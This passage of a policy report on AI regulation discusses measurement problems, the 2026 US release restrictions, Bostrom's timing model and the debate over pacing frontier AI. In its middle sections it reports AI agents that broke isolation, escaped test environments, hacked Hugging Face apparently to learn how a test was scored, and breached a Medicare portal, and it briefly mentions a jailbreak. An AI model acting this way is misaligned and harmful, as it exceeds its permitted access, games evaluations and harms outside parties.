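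Many measures of AI activity are ratios. If Europe invests $10 billion of a world total of $100 billion and American investment then grows by $100 billion, Europe's share halves even though European investment hasn't changed. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, give a real example from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. In mid-2024 the share of comparisons that included a Claude model fell from 34.6 to 16.4 per cent. Claude's success against the same opponents hardly changed, but new models had taken up more than half of the comparisons.

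Bertamini and colleagues prove the general point for an index of AI hiring relative to all hiring. When a researcher compares such an index with employment, the link they measure has three parts:

*measured link = effect of changes in total hiring + true effect of AI hiring + effect of shocks that hit both*

Readers can't tell from the published index how large each part is. The measured link can be positive or negative when AI hiring has no effect, and it can be zero when there is a real effect. More years of data don't solve this. Comparing Europe's share of AI investment before and after the AI Act has the same problem, because interest rates and the American boom changed at the same time.

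Even the totals are unreliable. Bertamini and colleagues added up European venture capital for AI in four ways, all from data that the OECD publishes:

| Countries counted | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All European countries in the data | $41.1 billion | $23.7 billion | $62.0 billion |
| The same without the United Kingdom | $18.2 billion | $13.2 billion | $18.7 billion |
| EU members, added together | $14.8 billion | $10.6 billion | $13.8 billion |
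| The OECD's own EU total | $42.0 billion | $30.0 billion | $39.5 billion |

The OECD's total for the EU is nearly three times the sum of its members' figures, and the researchers could not find out why. The data also record where the investor is based, so a French fund's stake in a Californian start-up counts as French. Investment rose by between 30 and 162 per cent in the year after the Act came into force, but the rise cannot be credited to the Act either. A single category of investment from Britain, which is not in the EU, made up over half of the largest figure.

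A better study would need a comparison group. This is as hard to find for the AI Act as for the data protection law, because both laws also apply to foreign companies that serve Europeans.

Both sides of the American debate rely on older evidence. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, draws on existing research on regulation and innovation to argue that the greatest cost of state AI laws will be the products that never appear. He also notes that fewer than 100 of the more than 600 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 became law, so the number of bills is a poor measure of the burden. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules often speed up innovation, but acknowledges in a footnote that much of the research concerns environmental regulation.

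### American release restrictions in 2026

The United States has no general AI licensing law, but in 2026 its government temporarily kept some frontier models off the market. An executive order in June, which by its terms created no licensing requirement, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and users regained access on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

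*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes the result as licensing in practice. The Cato Institute agrees and considers it worse than formal licensing. It calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but says the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds under powers that Congress has defined. AI companies had no published standard to meet and no warning that the government might use export controls.

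The government's reasons are known mainly second-hand. According to the Cato Institute, another private company had reported a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Claude Fable. Officials relied on verbal evidence and produced no expert evaluation, although Anthropic said officials had earlier tested the model and assured the company it was safe. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials may have good reason to keep a jailbreak's details secret, but that doesn't explain why they can't publish the standard a model has to meet. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the withdrawal was a mistaken restriction or prevented serious harm.

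The withdrawal also affected many more people than the order targeted. The export controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models, and Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned with tighter safeguards, which the Cato Institute says limit its abilities and send more requests to weaker models. Some of the loss to users therefore continued after 1 July.

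The Cato Institute doesn't estimate how much users lost. If the withdrawn models were worth $20 billion a year more to users than the alternatives, losing them for 19 days cost users about $1 billion. Businesses that had built products around the models would have lost more, at least for a time, and companies planning products now have to allow for the possibility of another sudden withdrawal.

### Break-ins by AI agents

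In the same summer, AI agents caused some of the harm that early regulation is supposed to prevent. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

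Premarket approval would probably not have prevented this attack, because the attack began during a company's own test and approval would require more such tests. California's SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports, was already in force and did not stop the attack. A rule requiring secure isolation and constant monitoring during tests might have worked if inspectors had checked compliance. A written assurance would not have been enough, because the agents were already supposed to be isolated.

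California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Whether that is true also matters for the timing of regulation, because legislators could have required better safeguards beforehand if OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, but not if it was as unforeseeable to everyone as the harm from CFCs once was.

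In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A duty to report quickly could not have stopped the breach, but if OpenAI knew about it at once, officials would have learned of it under such a duty several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

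Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026, after the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins. Earlier enforcement might have made the companies more careful, or it might have made no difference, because some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such tests, according to The Next Web. Postponing the high-risk rules did not contribute to the break-ins, since those rules deal with uses such as assessing students.

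These incidents show that permissive regulation has let AI companies put outsiders at risk without their consent. They are much weaker evidence for any particular law, because most of the rules under debate concern the release of models.

### Costs without a figure

Several of the largest costs of AI rules and of their absence appear to have no published estimate, and some cannot yet be estimated reliably.

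| Cost | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Complying with the EU's high-risk rules | The rules don't apply until December 2027, so every figure is a forecast |
| AI products that developers never launched in Europe | Abandoned plans leave few records, and no similar market escaped the law |
| Harm from high-risk systems during the postponement | Nobody has to report most of it until the rules apply |
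| The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 | An estimate would need data on what users did instead |
| The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare | The companies and agencies involved hold most of the records |
| Danger that the US restrictions may have prevented | The government has not published its evidence |

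## The case for and against slowing frontier AI development

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international agreement, according to IFP, a US think tank. Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability, by agreement or by law, to leave time for safety work. Supporters hope the extra time would prevent a catastrophe. Opponents can reply with the drug-lag argument on a far larger scale. If advanced AI would cure most diseases, delaying it would mean the deaths of people those cures would have saved.

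### Bostrom's cut-off

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning that AI might wipe out humanity, gives the most detailed version of that reply in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would eventually prevent nearly all deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions more deaths.

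Bostrom counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would lead to treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

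*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*, or *x < 97 per cent*

If the new treatments would extend the remaining 40 years to only 60, the condition is *(1 − x) × 60 > 40*, and the cut-off falls to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent cut-off also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, which Bostrom uses as his medium case, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 as about 33. The cut-off falls to 44 per cent, or to 72 per cent if life after the launch would also be twice as good. The discount rate matters as much here as it did in Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adoption.

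### How long a delay is worth

The cut-off compares launching now with never launching. If safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time, it may be better to wait and then launch. In Bostrom's model, people who wait have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year (1 in 40), so another year's delay is worthwhile roughly as long as

*fall in AI risk during the year > 2.5 per cent × chance that a launch would succeed*

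Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by 5 percentage points and costs about 1.25 points, since half of the people who die that year would have died in a launch anyway. Later years cut the risk by less and cost more. Bostrom's exact formula is

*best delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]*

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the yearly rate at which research reduces it, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

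| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best delay if risk is 5 per cent today | If it is 20 per cent | If it is 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | None | None | None |
| 10 per cent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 per cent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress in safety favours an early launch because people die while waiting and the launch gets hardly any safer. Very fast progress also keeps the delay short, because research soon removes most of the danger. The longest delays occur at intermediate rates of progress. In the case where the best delay in the model is 9.4 years, the launch still has a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

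The model also overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, about three times the actual number. Bostrom spreads each person's risk of death evenly over the rest of their life, but much of the world's population is young, and most young people will die decades from now. At the real death rate, under 0.8 per cent a year, it would be worth waiting longer.

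Bostrom then allows for research that speeds up once the dangerous system exists and people can study it directly. In that version, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": moving quickly until the system is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

### Whose lives, and whose consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, even though Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers take them seriously. Bostrom says he is postponing that question, and cites his own 2003 finding that very long delays can be best when future people count. Including them changes the answer a great deal. Suppose that 100 billion more people will be born over the next thousand years if humanity survives. If every life counts equally, a one-year delay that led to 62 million deaths would be worthwhile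 if it cut the chance of extinction by just 0.06 percentage points.

A plan that was certain to kill nine in ten people alive now, chosen by lottery, and let the rest live 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die, so the plan would be acceptable under his basic model. He also allows for people who value each extra year less than the one before, but with his medium setting on a standard curve, the highest acceptable probability of doom falls only from 97 to about 93 per cent. Almost everyone would call the lottery mass murder, so average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters.

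Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He expects most would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Nobody seems to have asked them carefully, and a very ill person might well answer differently from a healthy one. But surgeons need their patients' consent, and the operation in Bostrom's analogy would be performed on everyone, whether or not they agreed. Häggström thinks developers should obtain the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before proceeding. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, though he says his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

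### Proposals to slow down

Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly, though in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he accepts much of the case for speed. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

He gives two reasons. AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

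Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because researchers could have learned very little about dangerous agents from the models of the time. Current models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom makes a similar point about studying the real system, but Amodei thinks that stage has already begun.

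Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds proposals for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

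The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, wants a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a recommendation and not a forecast, describes a future in which the United States and China slow AI down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out what the United States could do before any agreement with China.

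| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies can store up training data for when the pause ends |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when the models are less dangerous |
| Older models for research | AI may help with AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier | Inspectors have to decide what counts as AI research |
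| Limit on risk | Each company may add at most 1 per cent a month to the risk of existential catastrophe | Assessors have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened |

The group prefers the limit on risk in principle, because it slows companies only when they are doing something dangerous. But it concedes that a limit of 1 per cent a month is "enormously high". With three companies, it would allow a total risk of about 40 per cent over 17 months.

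Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's view that Amodei is asking for too little. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing to China. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make the risk very small.

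### Replies from opponents

Grech (2026) writes in *Dario Is Right* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, but that President Trump rejected pacing, saying it would give China an advantage. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips and would lose business in a slowdown, had also disagreed, as Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

The objection about China is serious if the country that slows down would otherwise have used its lead to make AI safer. But the AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to learn from or steal. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead during a short delay, though this effect couldn't protect the lead for many years.

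Critics have also questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its head proposed slowing it. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself. The 1962 drug law helped the largest companies, and limits on AI could do the same. Ben Goertzel (2026), who has long worked on human-level AI, is sceptical for a different reason. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, he rejects the claim that building superintelligence would kill everyone.

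Bostrom adds many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while companies wait, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse another one when they need it. A brief moratorium could become permanent, as with GM crops.

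He is least worried about a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, because that pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he thinks any such lead would be only a few months. An international ban could last much longer, which would also make it more likely to become permanent.

Some people who want rapid AI progress support pacing. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Pacing could speed up progress overall if, without it, a major accident would lead to a panicked ban.

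### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Supporters of pacing usually promise that AI will not become too dangerous and that the delay will not be long enough for a rival to take the lead. A November 2026 model by the economist Li Gan tests whether a government can keep both promises. It covers the period from when AI fully automates programming to when it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything.

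A company in the model divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Its models can cause a catastrophe, by which Gan means an irreversible loss of human control, while they are running or when the company trains a stronger one:

*monthly danger = (danger of running the model + danger per advance × speed of advance) × e⁻ˢ*

Here *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the danger. Slowing down without learning anything doesn't help, because the company still makes every advance and spends more time running each dangerous model. In the model, if safety research achieves nothing, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of computing power raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule requiring older models for research raises it by 16.8 points.

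Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project's example, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Careful regulation cuts that to 40 per cent, and a rival needs about a year to catch up. He then works out what these numbers require:

1. Monthly dangers add up to a total *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is *1 − e⁻ᴴ*. A 75 per cent chance means a total of 1.39, and a 40 per cent chance means 0.51.
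2. Gan assumes that the improvement comes from a 12-month pause at the start. Each month of ordinary safety research must then remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Twelve months leave 36 per cent of it, or 0.49, and the danger during the pause adds 0.02.
3. He sets a ceiling of about 5 per cent a month for three companies together. Without safety research, merely running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times.
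4. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months.
5. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

Under the policy that comes closest to this limit, the company spends the first year only on safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples over that year. The company can then follow its original development schedule using an eighth of its computing power instead of half and devote the rest to safety, but customers get nothing until month 30.

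| Policy | Safety productivity needed to keep both promises (assumed level = 1) | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75 per cent | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power for safety | 0.69 | 8 per cent at a productivity of 0.69, 2 per cent at 1 | 13 per cent |
| A year of safety research, then the usual small share for safety | 1.08 | 9 per cent at 1, though this breaks the ceiling | 4.7 per cent |
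| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40 per cent of computing power for safety | 1 | 8 per cent at 1 | 4.1 per cent |

Giving up 13 per cent of five years' services for a fall from 75 to 8 per cent means losing all service for the first two years. The loss seems small because computing power grows so fast that most of the five-year value comes later. The 13 per cent also leaves out people who die waiting for a cure, which is Bostrom's main concern.

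The AI Futures Project offered the 75 and 40 per cent figures as examples and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan's 8.3 per cent a month depends on those two guesses and on his assumption about the pause. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. The model also assumes that companies obey, assessors can measure the danger, and early safety knowledge still works on later AI systems. Its most useful part is the method for checking whether two promises are compatible, which also works with other numbers.

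The best time to slow down depends on the same assumptions. In Gan's basic case, a month of delay is most valuable at the start and does more harm than good after about month 16, because the existing model is already dangerous. That contradicts Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. But if the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves to month nine.

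### How much safety a month buys

Bostrom and Gan disagree less than their conclusions suggest. With Gan's 75 per cent risk and 8.3 per cent monthly improvement, Bostrom's formula puts the best delay at about three years and four months, which is longer than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The table uses Bostrom's model to show how much of the remaining risk a month of research must remove for any delay to be worthwhile.

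| Risk today | Needed each month, with Bostrom's death rate | Needed each month, with the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 3.8 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0.05 per cent |

Gan's 8.3 per cent is well above every figure in the table. If the true value is 1 per cent, someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent should launch now, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent should wait. This assumes that they count only people alive today. The hurdle is lower for anyone who also counts future generations.

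Amodei and Lifland both want a slowdown, but they disagree about how quickly safety research would progress during one. Amodei thinks today's models have made this research productive enough for an extra year or two to matter a great deal. Lifland expects much slower progress, which justifies a longer delay if the risk is high. An accelerationist can accept either estimate of the danger and still oppose a pause if the research would achieve almost nothing or would go just as fast without one.

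According to Gan, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Researchers can count the flaws they find in a model, but they don't know how much fixing those flaws lowers the chance of losing control of a later model. Even a rough lower limit on that effect would be valuable. In Gan's scenario, a government that could rule out productivity below the assumed level could keep both promises by giving up 4.1 per cent of five years' services, whereas one that could rule out only values below 0.69 would have to give up 13 per cent.

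## Rules designed to be corrected

Nobody has measured how much a month of AI safety research reduces the danger, so a government that picks a date for regulating frontier AI will probably pick the wrong one. But it can write rules that are easy to correct. Regulators have tried this with medicines and financial services, and legislatures have begun to try it with AI.

### Approve first, confirm later

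The FDA created accelerated approval during the AIDS crisis to get drugs for serious diseases to patients sooner. A company must show that its drug changes a stand-in measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict longer or better lives. The company can then sell the drug while it runs further trials to confirm the benefit. If those trials fail, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

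The agency granted 278 of these approvals between 1992 and 2021, and half became full approvals after a median of 3.2 years, according to Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*. They cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients 263,000 extra life-years by 2022, or about three and a half months per patient.

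Other patients took drugs that turned out not to help. In *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023) counted 66 cancer uses that the FDA had approved this way since 2009. Fifteen had lost approval because the drug was no better than standard care. The evidence used to confirm a benefit can also be weak. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, only 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant effect on overall survival.

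Mistaken approvals of cancer drugs have taken longer to withdraw than successful ones took to confirm. In 1992–2013, full approval took an average of 4.3 years and withdrawal took 9.5 years. In 2014–2024, the averages fell to 2.3 and 3.2 years. Some of that improvement may not be real. If the periods refer to when the FDA first approved each drug, the later averages leave out approvals that are still unresolved and may take many more years.

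The delay arises partly because a company already selling a drug has little to gain from finishing a trial that could end its sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial once their doctor can prescribe the drug. RAPS, an association for people who work in regulation, reports that more than half of confirmatory studies missed the agreed date. FDA data on cancer drugs suggest that starting the confirmatory trial before the first approval could shorten the delay. Full approval took three years on average if the trial was already running at first approval and 4.9 years if it started later, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. Companies with promising drugs may start their trials sooner, which would explain part of the gap.

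In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that the second trial be under way before approval, and gave it a quicker procedure for withdrawal. The two withdrawals that companies contested under the old procedure took 11 and 30 months. The only one contested since then took seven months. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* still found 24 overdue trial requirements as of January 2026, seven of them more than a year late.

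A faster procedure doesn't help if the agency is unwilling to use it. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for a fatal muscle disease. Key staff had wanted the drug to restore a missing protein to at least 10 per cent of its normal level, but the level had stayed below 1 per cent. The maker missed its deadline for confirming a benefit and still sells the drug. Users can make a provisional approval as hard to withdraw as an industry can. When the FDA told the same company to stop shipping another treatment, after several patients had died of liver failure, parents campaigned to get it back and the agency partly gave way.

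A provisional licence for an AI model would have an additional weakness because it would use test scores as the stand-in measure, and nobody has established how well those scores predict a catastrophe.

### Supervised trials

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product on a small scale for a limited time while the regulator watches and advises. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2016. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to the government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials.

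*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses differences in when firms entered the British sandbox to estimate its effect. After entering, firms raised 15 per cent more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by 50 per cent. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) finds signs of benefits beyond the participants. But the regulator chose which firms to admit, and if it favoured firms that were about to grow quickly, they would have raised more money anyway.

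Funding is also a poor measure of success for a scheme meant to catch mistakes, because a sandbox that persuaded investors to back a harmful product would score just as well. To judge whether sandboxes reduce the harm from wrong decisions, researchers would need to know how many bad products the regulator stopped and how many customers those products hurt before it did.

The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes, originally by August 2026. Ahern doubts that companies will find them attractive. The sandboxes can't relax legal rules, and a company that completes one gets no presumption that its product complies with the Act. Companies may also hesitate to reveal confidential work. If national authorities interpret the Act differently, companies that do take part may look for the most lenient authority.

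A cap on customers would do little to reduce some of the dangers of frontier AI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a company test and had no customers.

### Expiry dates and reviews

Dickinson and Frazier argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that legislators are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Companies reorganise around a new statute and some people come to profit from it, so it stays in force even if it works badly. They would rather let courts apply ordinary liability law to AI. If legislators insist on a statute, Dickinson and Frazier recommend a sunset clause, which ends the law unless legislators renew it, and a sunrise clause, which delays it until regulators can enforce it. They would also schedule a review of whether the law worked.

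They offer no figures on what legislatures do when an expiry date arrives, but the US Congress has treated two expiring laws differently. The drug user-fee law of 1992 expires every five years, and Congress has always renewed it, often with substantial changes. In 2007, after Vioxx, it used the renewal to let the FDA order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years in 1998, then kept extending the ban until making it permanent in 2016. One difference is that the FDA would have lost much of its budget if the fees had lapsed, so the agency, the companies and Congress all had to negotiate. Two examples aren't enough to tell which outcome is more common.

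Expiry dates can also end good laws. If a law has a four-in-five chance of being renewed each time it expires, it has about an even chance of surviving three renewals. By then the industry may have gained the political power that Callander describes, and it would only have to block a renewal, which is easier than winning a repeal. An expiry date on an exemption, such as the one that protects websites from lawsuits over users' posts, would instead make the industry argue for keeping the exemption.

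A sunrise clause, which delays a rule until set conditions are met, would have suited the EU's high-risk AI rules, because their original start date came before the technical standards were ready. But such a clause gives anyone who wants to delay the rules a reason to hold up the preparations.

### Collecting evidence before setting limits

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that waiting for proof before regulating can prevent anyone from finding it. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. They may also have reason not to write down a danger, because a lawyer could later use an engineer's email against them in court. A clean record can also be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

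Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a limit, but it is also a reason to require developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents, because these duties supply the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

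Some critics fear that such duties lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how a democracy should work. They are less convincing when they call the possible cost of registration "practically negligible", because procedures can be expensive. Dickinson and Frazier cite American environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each and whose benefits the government has barely studied. The number of new apps fell by almost half after Europe introduced its data protection law, which mixes procedures with limits. Frontier developers could easily afford a similar burden, so their argument is strongest if the duties apply only to frontier developers.

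California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a study of the problem in September 2024, when he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It draws on several histories:

| Case | What happened | Lesson for AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| The early internet | Design decisions persisted after risks emerged | Consider safety before a design spreads |
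| Tobacco | Companies suppressed independent research | Require public disclosure |
| Energy | Companies documented climate risks internally | Have outsiders check what companies say |

These cases have the same bias as the European Environment Agency's histories: the dangers all proved real, so the cases can't show how often disclosure would turn up nothing useful. Bommasani and colleagues also describe pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as cases where regulation helped both innovation and public trust. Casper's team had criticised an earlier article by Bommasani and others for demanding too much proof, but both groups now want policies that generate evidence.

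SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, follows this approach. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
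| Takes effect | Already in force | 1 January 2027 |
| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| How the rules can change | A state department recommends new definitions to the legislature | The state's financial regulator can write rules |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the reporting deadlines. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the law's definitions, but legislators removed that power (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). The RAISE Act and SB 53 may conflict with federal efforts to limit state AI regulation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

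SB 53 did not cover the most informative incident of its first year, the attack on Hugging Face. California officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway. A company can learn a great deal from near misses, so a law meant to collect evidence should cover them.

The law also relies heavily on trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that officials have no systematic way to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, and must depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the law's protections for whistleblowers.

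### Duties that start at a measured capability

Legislators can also set a duty in advance that takes effect only when the technology reaches a specified threshold. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests this for automated AI research, in response to the employees who asked the government to prepare for pacing. A federal centre that tests AI would publish guidelines on which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and at what level. If a company passed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move staff and computing power from that research to other work, such as serving customers, making its models safer or helping society withstand attacks.

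IFP doesn't think current conditions justify a slowdown, and says paced research could still advance much faster than research does today. A trigger is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing about the future. Someone who thinks AI will never automate its own development loses nothing by accepting a limit that applies only if it does. Published thresholds would also have given Anthropic a standard to meet before the government forced it to withdraw two models in June 2026.

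The main difficulty is choosing what to measure. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent models are improving on a faster trend, but IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A trigger based on faster progress could therefore have gone off under one set of tests and not the other. Computing power is easier to measure, but ordinary models soon pass any fixed level. New York replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is even easier to check, but it is a very poor measure of danger. Casper and colleagues accept crude thresholds for registration because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork, but a crude threshold for halting research could do far more harm.

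Delays and errors in testing also force a regulator to choose between acting early and acting late. Suppose it wants to intervene before models can complete research tasks that take a person 100 hours. The length of task they can handle doubles every 3.6 months, companies test every three months, and the tests detect only half of a model's ability. A model that scores just below the threshold could be 1.8 times as capable by the next test. To be sure of acting in time, the regulator would have to set the threshold at a score of 28 hours. If the tests were accurate, the rule could take effect more than six months too soon.

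Better tests would narrow that gap, and the regulator could move the threshold as it learned more, much as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive limit. Both need expertise that the US government mostly lacks. IFP wants Congress to give the testing centre at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies.

### Can a light law be strengthened?

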